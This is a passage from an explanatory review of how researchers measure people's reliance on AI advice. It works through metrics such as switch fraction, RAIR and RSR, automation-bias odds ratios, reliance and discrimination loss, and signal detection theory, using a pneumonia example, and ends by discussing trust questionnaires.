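In a sequential protocol, people decide before they see the advice and may then revise their answer, whereas in a concurrent protocol they see the advice from the start. If the pneumonia study had been concurrent, researchers would know only that the doctors accepted 66 of the AI's 80 correct answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. They could calculate accuracy, the agreement fraction and the traditional rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, but not the switch fraction.

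The concurrent record alone does not show whether the advice had any effect. A second group of doctors could be right 72% of the time on their own and ignore the AI completely, yet by coincidence reach the same answer as the AI in 66 of the cases where it is right and 14 of those where it is wrong. Their concurrent record would be identical to that of the first group, who changed 16 of their answers because of the AI. A comparison group working without the AI would show that the first group benefited from the advice on average, but not which answers the advice changed.

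Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also changes the behavior researchers are trying to measure. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone who has already worked through a case is mentally prepared when the advice arrives and may stick to their first answer. They cite evidence that deciding first can reduce over-reliance. A sequential study may therefore underestimate how often doctors would follow an AI whose diagnosis is on the screen when they open the scan. Asking for two decisions on every case is also impractical in many workplaces.

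As an alternative, Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on data from people working without advice to predict what each user would have decided alone. This would allow a concurrent protocol, but the first decisions would be estimates, and any errors in them would carry over into the measures of reliance.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the four labelled combinations to define two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

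$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases with the person first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with the person first right and the AI wrong}}$$

For the doctors, RAIR is 14/28, or 50%, and RSR is 6/8, or 75%. Higher is better for both, but neither means much alone, because someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse.

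Comparing RAIR, the rate of switching to right advice, with 100% minus RSR, the rate of switching to wrong advice, shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. The doctors switch to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time, so they can partly tell the two apart. If the two rates were equal, the doctors would show no such ability, however high RAIR or RSR was.

This comparison changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI, which was wrong for half of the reviews. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

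| Group | RAIR | RSR | Switches to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Advice with explanation | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

The group without explanations switched to right advice almost exactly as rarely as to wrong advice. The high RSR of 71.9% therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers, although Schemmer and colleagues read it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

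Explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result, while the small fall in RSR could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people were not simply following the AI more often, since this would have lowered RSR significantly. The gap between the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice grew from about 1 point to 8, but each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment is too small to show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

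The experiment also illustrates the difference between trust and reliance. RAIR rose with explanations, but average trust ratings barely changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to have higher RAIR and lower RSR, which fits the idea that they followed more of its advice, both good and bad.

### When acceptance and accuracy rise but discrimination falls

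Now suppose the AI explains its advice on the same 100 scans, and the doctors give the same first answers. They switch to the AI's answer in 21 of the 28 cases where only the AI is right, and in 6 of the 8 where only their first answer is right.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 91% |
| Override rate, all cases | 20% | 9% |
| Override rate, disagreements only | 56% | 25% |
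| Switch fraction | 44% | 75% |
| RAIR | 50% | 75% |
| RSR | 75% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 75% |

With explanations, the doctors switch to the AI's advice 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so they can no longer tell good advice from bad. A hospital that measured only acceptance and accuracy would miss this and call the explanations a success, because both have gone up.

Accuracy rose because the AI was right in 28 of the 36 disagreements, so following it more often would help even if the doctors chose at random when to do so. They gained seven right answers and lost four. With a weaker AI, the same behaviour would do harm. If the AI had been right in 16 of the disagreements and the doctors in 20, the doctors would have gained four right answers and lost ten because of the explanations, and their accuracy would have fallen from 75% to 69%.

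Even with the better AI, the doctors would do better by accepting every answer, which would make them right 80% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the example, this requires the doctors to reject more wrong answers than right ones. They reject 6 wrong and 14 right answers without explanations, and 2 wrong and 7 right ones with them, so their reliance isn't appropriate in either case. Accuracy can rise because people follow the AI more often or because they choose better when to follow it, and the final score doesn't show which.

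Real experiments raise the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw the AI's advice as a whole, and by 3.8 points when they saw it in parts. But explanations did not have a detectably different effect on how often participants followed correct advice than on how often they followed incorrect advice. The researchers therefore warn against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

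### Automation bias and conservatism bias as odds

Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias by comparing how often people given wrong advice abandon a right first answer with how often they keep it. A second ratio compares how often people whose first answer was wrong reject right advice with how often they accept it. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, call this second ratio conservatism bias, Campagner and colleagues call it self-anchoring bias, and Casolin and colleagues call it detrimental algorithmic aversion.

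Both measures are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the number in which it doesn't. In the formulas, the three digits stand for the first decision, the advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and $N$ is the number of all cases:

$$\text{Automation bias} = \frac{n_{100}/(N-n_{100})}{n_{101}/(N-n_{101})}$$

$$\text{Conservatism bias} = \frac{n_{010}/(N-n_{010})}{n_{011}/(N-n_{011})}$$

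Without explanations, the doctors' automation bias is (2/98) / (6/94) = 0.32. With explanations it is (6/94) / (2/98) = 3.13, so they abandon correct answers much more often than they keep them. Their conservatism bias falls from 1.00 to 0.28 because they also accept more correct advice.

According to Campagner and colleagues, a value below or close to 1 gives no significant indication of automation bias. This reading can be too generous, because at 0.32 the doctors still abandon a quarter of the correct answers that the AI contradicts, which might be unacceptable in a hospital. Campagner and colleagues also state that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0%, but under their formula it equals 1 when RSR is 50% and grows without limit as RSR approaches 0%.

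Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to RAIR and RSR because the ratios use the whole sample, which they say can reduce statistical uncertainty. RSR can indeed be imprecise. In the example, RSR is 75% but is based on eight cases, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 93%.

But the odds ratio depends on the same eight cases. If researchers added 900 scans on which the doctors and the AI agreed, the automation bias without explanations would barely change, from 0.32 to 0.33, and the researchers would learn nothing more about how doctors react to wrong advice. To learn more, they need more cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right, which are rare when the AI is very accurate.

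The ratios show differences that the agreement fraction does not. Campagner and colleagues compared a study of 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans with one of seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays. The final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time in the MRI study and 72% in the X-ray study. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of all cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. Their conservatism bias was 6.94, compared with 0.20 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists mostly agreed with the AI because they had reached the same answer on their own. The X-ray study had only 12 images, so its figures are rough, but the contrast is large.

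A simpler measure of automation bias is the rate at which wrong advice overturns correct first judgements. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes this measure and credits it to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The rate again depends on the denominator. Without explanations, the doctors made two harmful switches, which is 2% of all 100 cases but 25% of the eight in which such a switch was possible.

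### Should all studies use the same measures?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 | Needs a first decision |
|---|---|---|
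| Final accuracy | 16 | No |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Depends on the definition |
| RAIR | 10 | Yes |
| RSR | 9 | Yes |
| Agreement fraction | 8 | No |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Depends on the definition |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 | Yes |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 | Yes |
| Weight of advice | 1 | Yes |

The number of studies that use the switch fraction is uncertain because the review's text says eight and its table lists seven. Accuracy after initial disagreement is the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. In the pneumonia example, this measure rises from 56% to 64% with explanations, so it would also hide the loss of discrimination.

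The review argues for a common set of measures so that researchers can compare results across studies, and its tables support this. Only two of the 22 studies reported both over-reliance and RAIR, so for most of the studies, a reader can't check whether an intervention that improved one measure also improved the other. Four studies reported over-reliance but neither under-reliance nor RAIR, even though an interface that made people reject every recommendation would get a perfect score on over-reliance.

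Studies may also use "over-reliance" to mean different things. By the traditional definition, the doctors without explanations over-relied in 14 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only for abandoning a right first answer, which happened in 2 of 8 cases, or 25%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the same two cases by all 36 disagreements, giving 6%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes over-reliance as failing to rely on oneself when one outperforms the AI. That definition depends on the relative abilities of the person and the AI, not on whether a particular piece of advice was wrong.

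A single standard would have drawbacks too. A hospital that wants to know how many patients its AI harms needs to measure harmful switches as a share of all patients, whereas a psychologist studying how easily doctors give in to wrong advice needs to measure them as a share of the cases in which doctors could have given in. Requiring RAIR and RSR would also rule out concurrent studies, which are closer to the way many people use AI at work.

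Combining everything into one score creates other problems. Campagner and colleagues propose an overall rate of appropriate reliance that counts a case in which the person and the AI were both right only if the person became more confident after seeing the advice. A radiologist who was already correct and fully confident can't become more confident, so her case counts as a failure. This may be one reason the MRI study scored only 0.28, even though the radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice.

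For yes-or-no tasks, researchers could avoid much of the dispute by publishing the number of cases in each of the eight combinations. Readers could then calculate any of the rates and odds ratios above, whichever view the researchers preferred. In the pneumonia example, readers would need only eight numbers for each condition to see that explanations had raised accuracy and removed discrimination.

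Counting right and wrong answers works less well for the advice people get from language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A programmer might get code that works but contains a security flaw, keep most of it and rewrite the rest. To measure her reliance, researchers would have to decide which parts of the code count as separate pieces of advice. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed right answer to compare the user's decision with.

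## Is the loss due to how often users follow the AI, or to which cases they choose?

In the pneumonia example, explanations led the doctors to follow the AI more often, which helped, but also made them worse at choosing when to follow it. In *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how much accuracy, or whatever else the decision is meant to achieve, is lost when users follow the AI too often or too rarely, and how much is lost when they follow it in the wrong cases.

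### The objection to judging advice by how it turned out

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same people. With explanations, the doctors are right 75% of the time, compared with 60% alone and 80% for the AI. They would do better by always following the AI, so they seem to under-rely on it. But when they initially disagreed with it, they accepted 6 of its 8 wrong answers and rejected only 7 of its 28 right ones, so they also seem to over-rely on it. It is therefore unclear whether to encourage the doctors to follow the AI more or to warn them against it.

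The two findings are compatible if researchers use the terms only to count different kinds of mistake, since a doctor can make both. They conflict when researchers use the terms to say whether people follow the AI too often or too rarely.

The usual definition also doesn't account for what a doctor could have known. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right about a scan and she has a 60% chance. Following the AI is sensible, but if it turns out to be wrong, a researcher will record over-reliance. The researcher would record the same mistake if the AI's chance had been 61%, when the choice hardly mattered. Guo et al. (2024) say in the conference version of the paper that their motivation is closest to that of Fok and Weld, who distinguish "outcome-graded" from "strategy-graded" reliance. In the strategy-graded sense, a decision is judged by how well the person and the AI could each be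 expected to do.

### Splitting the loss step by step

Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who must choose between a human's prediction and an AI's. In the pneumonia example, the doctors are the decision-makers, and their own first answers are the human predictions.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker picks the AI's prediction. For yes-or-no answers, this equals the switch fraction, which is 16/36 (44%) without explanations and 27/36 (75%) with them.

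The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must always follow the same predictor. The AI alone scores 80 and the doctors alone score 60, so the baseline is 80.

The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to pick the better prediction in each case. We assume for now that this information always shows which predictions are right. The ideal decision-maker then gets 88 cases right, made up of 52 where both predictions are right, 28 where only the AI is right and 8 where only the doctors are right. The other 12 go wrong because both predictions are wrong.

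The benchmark minus the baseline is the value of combining the two predictors, which Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation. Here it is 8 points. The ideal decision-maker reaches the benchmark by following the AI in 28 of the 36 disagreements, or 78%, which is the appropriate reliance level. Anyone who follows the AI less often under-relies on it, and anyone who follows it more often over-relies. By this definition both groups of doctors under-rely, although the group with explanations does so only slightly.

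The last step is to ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the doctors did, while still choosing the best cases. Guo and colleagues call this score the mis-reliant rational benchmark. With $R$ for the rational benchmark, $R^m$ for the mis-reliant one, $B$ for the doctors' actual score and $\Delta$ for the value of combining, the two losses are:

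$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 88 | 88 |
| Best score at the doctors' reliance level | 52 + 16 + 8 = 76 | 52 + 27 + 8 = 87 |
| Doctors' actual score | 72 | 75 |
| Reliance loss, in points | 88 − 76 = 12 | 88 − 87 = 1 |
| Discrimination loss, in points | 76 − 72 = 4 | 87 − 75 = 12 |
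| Reliance loss, divided by 8 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Discrimination loss, divided by 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A team does worse than the baseline when its two normalised losses add up to more than 1, as they do for both groups here. Explanations removed almost all of the reliance loss but tripled the discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each type of loss. If the reliance loss is larger, designers should change how often people follow the AI overall, for example by telling them how accurate it is. If the discrimination loss is larger, people need information about individual cases, such as a confidence score or an explanation that shows where the AI is likely to fail.

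### What an ideal decision-maker could know

A benchmark of 88 is unrealistic because nobody reading a scan can always tell whether the doctor or the AI is right. Suppose the only useful information is whether the AI's confidence is high or low, and the 36 disagreements divide as follows.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 6 |

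The best strategy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high and the doctors when it is low. This scores 52 + 24 + 6 = 82, so the value of combining falls from 8 points to 2. The appropriate reliance level falls to 26/36, or 72%. The doctors with explanations, whose reliance level is 75%, now slightly over-rely on the AI, although their behaviour has not changed.

The losses in points also shrink. Without explanations, the reliance loss is about 8.5 points and the discrimination loss 1.5. With explanations, they are 0.2 and 6.8. The pattern is the same as before, but each group's normalised total is larger because the divisor is now 2. Without explanations, the total loss falls from 16 points to 10, while the normalised total rises from 2 to 5. Researchers should therefore also report losses in points, particularly when the AI is so much better than people that combining the two adds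 little.

In real experiments, the information about a case may include the full text of a hotel review or a defendant's criminal history. Almost every case is therefore unique, and researchers can't count how often the AI is right in identical cases, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat the experiment's data as a complete description of the world. If each review appears with only one true answer, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows that answer, as in the version of the example that scores 88.

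For the lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and find whether the human or the AI does better in each group. More groups capture more information, but very small groups fit chance patterns in the data. They therefore choose the number of groups by checking the results on data they did not use for the clustering.

Their main results use the upper bound, which brings back some of the hindsight they object to, so discrimination loss includes mistakes that nobody could have avoided. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the lower bound.

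### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments. They plot the losses without giving the values, but the accuracy of the people and AI systems helps explain the results.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same data, reports that the AI was 87% accurate and unaided participants 51%. Guo and colleagues found that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI alone, because people who are barely better than chance can add little. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether a person and an AI together can outperform either alone.

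Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but the two groups had a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This is surprising because one figure for all reviews can't show which predictions are wrong. But it may have led people to disagree with the AI only on the reviews they felt surest about.

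The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used an AI about as accurate as people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part in which participants answered four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which led Bansal and colleagues to suspect over-reliance.

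The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning participants to trust the AI less would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. The teams also achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the AI alone, which the original comparison could not show.

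In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, laypeople predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others first made their own. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues report that those who decided first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so deciding first seems to have improved how often people followed the algorithm but not their choice of when to follow it. This result is less certain than the one for the LSAT questions, because Guo and colleagues reverse the difference in reliance loss in the appendix with the lower-bound analysis. That may be a slip in the wording, since they also write there that all the conclusions hold.

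Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at estimating the probability of arrest than at giving a yes-or-no answer. The scoring rule makes this comparison unreliable. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so someone who answered "50%" for every defendant would score 0.75. For yes-or-no answers, the score is simply accuracy, and the algorithm was right only 67% of the time in the cases that Berger and colleagues analysed. Comparing scores with and without advice within each task is more informative. With advice, people scored higher on probabilities but not clearly higher on yes-or-no answers.

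### Comparison with signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, also separates how often people say yes from how well they choose. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating right advice as the signal. The hit rate $H$, at which people switch to right advice, is RAIR, and the false alarm rate $F$, at which they switch to wrong advice, is 100% minus RSR. With $\Phi^{-1}$ converting each rate into a position on a standard normal curve, sensitivity $d'$ and bias $c$ are:

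$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

A $d'$ of zero means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive $c$ means they tend to reject advice, and a negative $c$ means they tend to accept it. The doctors' $d'$ was 0.67 without explanations and 0 with them, while their $c$ was 0.34 without explanations and −0.67 with them. Both methods show that explanations made the doctors more willing to follow the AI and worse at choosing when to follow it.

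The two methods can disagree because discrimination loss measures how many points doctors lose through poor choices, not how well they choose. A doctor who accepts every answer has a discrimination loss of zero, since even an ideal decision-maker who had to accept every answer would have no choice to make. If the doctors picked answers at random, their discrimination loss would be about 7 points when they accepted 16 answers and 12 points when they accepted 27. So part of the rise from 4 to 12 points in the example comes from the doctors losing their ability to choose, and part from following the AI more often.

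Reliance loss can be larger than the gain from changing only how often people follow the AI. Without explanations, the loss is 12 points. If the doctors kept their $d'$ of 0.67 but followed the AI in 28 disagreements instead of 16, the signal detection model predicts a score of about 78, a gain of only 6 points. At that $d'$, their best strategy would be to follow the AI nearly every time, which would score just over 80.

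Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong ones 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people had little ability to tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to follow the AI.

The researchers compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. The second person agreed with the AI's right answers 71% of the time and rejected its wrong ones 47% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5 and a $c$ of about −0.3. The ability to tell right answers from wrong was almost the same as with ordinary advice,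 so the improvement seems to have come mostly from following the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time.

Whether more of the loss comes from how often people follow the AI or from which cases they choose depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched the tie-breaking procedure just by accepting more advice. For a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they would have needed to be much better at choosing which advice to accept.

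Signal detection theory can also take account of what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the threshold that a person checking an AI's work should use:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{AI right})}{P(\text{AI wrong})} \times \frac{\text{payoff at stake when the AI is right}}{\text{payoff at stake when the AI is wrong}}$$

The stakes are the difference in payoff between responding correctly and incorrectly. A doctor should override the AI when her evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. In the example, the AI is right in 28 disagreements and wrong in 8, so with equal stakes $\beta^*$ is 3.5. If accepting a wrong answer does seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, $\beta^*$ falls to 0.5, and she should override the AI even when her evidence slightly favours it.

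### Where the assumptions fail

Guo and colleagues also need to know what each outcome is worth. If they score a doctor by accuracy when her main aim is not to miss pneumonia, they may count her caution as a mistake. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers behind the framework, complains in a 2024 blog post, *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, that many experiments that rank interfaces or explanations define the decision task too loosely to be informative. In a laboratory, researchers can set the value of each outcome by paying participants for correct answers, but in a hospital the harm from a missed diagnosis depends on the patient.

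The method also assumes that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. In Lai and Tan's experiment, one group judged reviews alone and other groups saw the AI's prediction alongside the review, so the human predictions have to come from different people. A participant who would have agreed with the AI anyway may count as having followed it, because someone who judged the review alone disagreed with the AI.

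Finally, the decision-maker can choose only between the two predictions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* calls this "selector logic". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may instead settle on an answer that neither member first proposed, or average two numerical estimates. In Fogliato's probability task, someone who first estimated 30% and then saw the algorithm's estimate of 60% could answer 45%, which might be better than either. Even in the pneumonia example, a doctor who looked again at one of the 12 scans that she and the AI both got wrong could correct it and exceed the supposed maximum of 88.

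Those shared mistakes also determine how much a team can gain by choosing between predictions. If the doctors had also made all 20 of the AI's mistakes, the benchmark would equal the baseline, and calculating the normalised losses would mean dividing by zero. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives mathematical limits on team performance and argues that overlapping errors probably explain why only 30% of studies in an earlier review found teams that beat both the human and the AI working alone.

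Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, relax two of these assumptions. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding a piece of information to the decisions people already make. This decision-maker can combine information in any way instead of picking one prediction. They can also check whether one AI adds more than another under a wide range of payoffs. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible value of the information, and unaided human decisions carried about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions made decisions that carried about 30%, less than half of what they could have obtained from the AI alone.

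They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. One AI used two features that participants could not interpret, while the other used only features they understood. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but the first could add more to what people already knew. The first AI reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. An explanation highlighting where the first AI added information raised its reduction to 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation. The gains are small, and the researchers had designed the task so that the first AI would have something to add.

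Neither loss can be used to tell which belief caused a mistake. A doctor may reject good advice because she underestimates the AI or because she overestimates herself. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) separated these causes in an online fact-checking experiment, where people responded too little to AI predictions. This was due more to overconfidence in their own information than to underconfidence in the AI, so persuading them that the AI was accurate would not, on its own, have addressed the larger cause.

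## How are trust and the clarity of explanations rated and tested?

Researchers usually ask for ratings as well, to learn about the beliefs behind people's decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included subjective ratings.

### The main trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system".

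Some researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 answers. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust. A single average can give the same score to people with very different opinions of a system. A doctor who has never used the system and answers 4 to every statement scores 4. A colleague who averages 5 on the trust statements and 5.4 on the distrust statements, because the system works well on adults and badly on children, also scores 4.

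Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether people's answers fit better when trust and distrust are scored as one scale or as two. They showed 1,485 people in the United States videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, with each system working well in some videos and failing in others. The failing chatbot got simple questions wrong, saying for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000. If trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, their correlation would be close to −1, and Jian and colleagues had found −0.95 or stronger. Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70, and a model with two separate factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, though still imperfectly. They advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. They also acknowledge that people sometimes misread negatively worded statements, which could produce a second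 factor even if trust and distrust belonged on one scale.

According to the Human–Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database, the original paper did not report testing the scale's reliability or validity. Later studies have provided some of this evidence. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the chatbot's average trust score was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), people read short descriptions of AI systems. A medical app scored 4.66 when described as having performed well and 2.66 when described as having performed badly.

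In the same study, trust scores strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But participants had only read about the systems, and they stated their intentions just after rating their trust, so the result does not show that the scale predicts what people do. McGrath and colleagues averaged the ratings of all 12 statements, against the advice of Scharowski and colleagues. They also developed a three-statement version for studies that measure trust repeatedly.

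McGrath and colleagues call Jian's questionnaire the Trust in Automation Scale, which is easy to confuse with the Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA) that Körber published in 2019. The TiA has 19 statements, rated from 1 to 5. Two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", measure trust itself. The others cover possible reasons for trust, including the system's competence and predictability, the user's familiarity with similar systems, and the developers' intentions. Researchers reverse the ratings for negative statements, then average each group separately, so the results can show, for example, that doctors think a system is competent but doubt that its developers care about them. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) confirms that Körber tested reliability and validity, but notes that two statements were added after the analysis.

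### Why 5 out of 7 is neither too high nor too low

In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, the good chatbot made no mistakes, yet its average trust score was only 4.57 out of 7. So if doctors rate their trust in their hospital's AI at 5, the hospital can't tell whether that is too high or too low without knowing how often the AI is right.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to set general limits for another questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which runs from 1 to 5. People watched a short video about facial recognition for policing or payments, answered the questionnaire, and picked a phrase to describe their trust. The researchers labelled scores of 2.30 or less "undertrust" and scores of 3.61 or more "overtrust". They based the upper limit on the answers of people who said they trusted the technology completely. The limits don't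 account for the technology's accuracy, so a score of 3.8 would count as overtrust whether a system was never wrong or wrong half the time. Beltrão and colleagues present the ranges as a starting point for interpretation and say that setting them was highly subjective.

Researchers could instead test AI systems of known accuracy and record the average score for each. That would show how people usually rate a system that is right 80% of the time, but if people usually trust such a system too much, the average would be too high.

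Probability ratings for each case, like those Steyvers and colleagues collected, can be compared directly with accuracy because both are on the same scale. They can also measure discrimination, which a questionnaire at the end of the session can't because it gives one score for the whole system.

### Asking about trust and accuracy in the same cases

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used both methods with 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers used five sets of 15 cases, with different levels of AI performance, and five introductions, which told participants different things about the AI's limitations. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction,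 its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The best estimates of accuracy earned a bonus.

Trust and trustworthiness both averaged 70, and estimated accuracy averaged 72. The three ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished between them. For single predictions, researchers may therefore lose little by asking only about accuracy, which they can check. However, people who rate the same case three times in a row may repeat their first answer, which would raise the correlations.

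The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Average trust did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy on the cases participants had seen, whichever introduction they had read. Estimated accuracy matched it in four of the five groups. Ventura and colleagues warn that this apparently good calibration may be due to chance. Averages can also match when ratings of individual cases are badly wrong.

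Participants also completed a 30-statement questionnaire about the system as a whole. The average score was 0.73 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score matched the AI's recall (the share of melanomas it detected) in four of the five groups, but in only one group did it match the accuracy participants had experienced. Because the questionnaire measures general trust, converting its score to a percentage doesn't establish whether to compare it with recall, accuracy or some other measure.

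Differences between the sets of cases shown to participants accounted for about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in how far those ratings were from the AI's measured performance. Ventura and colleagues interpret the 31% as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. Much of it may instead come from how the distance is calculated, since it changes with the AI's performance even when the ratings stay the same. Someone who always answers 70 is 5 points off if the AI is right 75% of the time and 15 points off if it is right 55% of the time.

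Calibration did not detectably improve over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had little feedback to learn from. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared trust with and without such feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

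### Rated clarity, tested understanding and readable text

Researchers may call an explanation clear because users say it is, because users can answer questions about it correctly, or because its text is short and simple.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, is a questionnaire in which users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and lets them know how trustworthy the system is. The score is the average rating. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, gave the scale to 196 people. One group rated an explanation with only accuracy percentages, and the other rated a visual map of the images the model was uncertain about. The groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly, although accuracy percentages don't explain how a model works. The scale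 may therefore measure people's general impression of an explanation more than what they learned from it.

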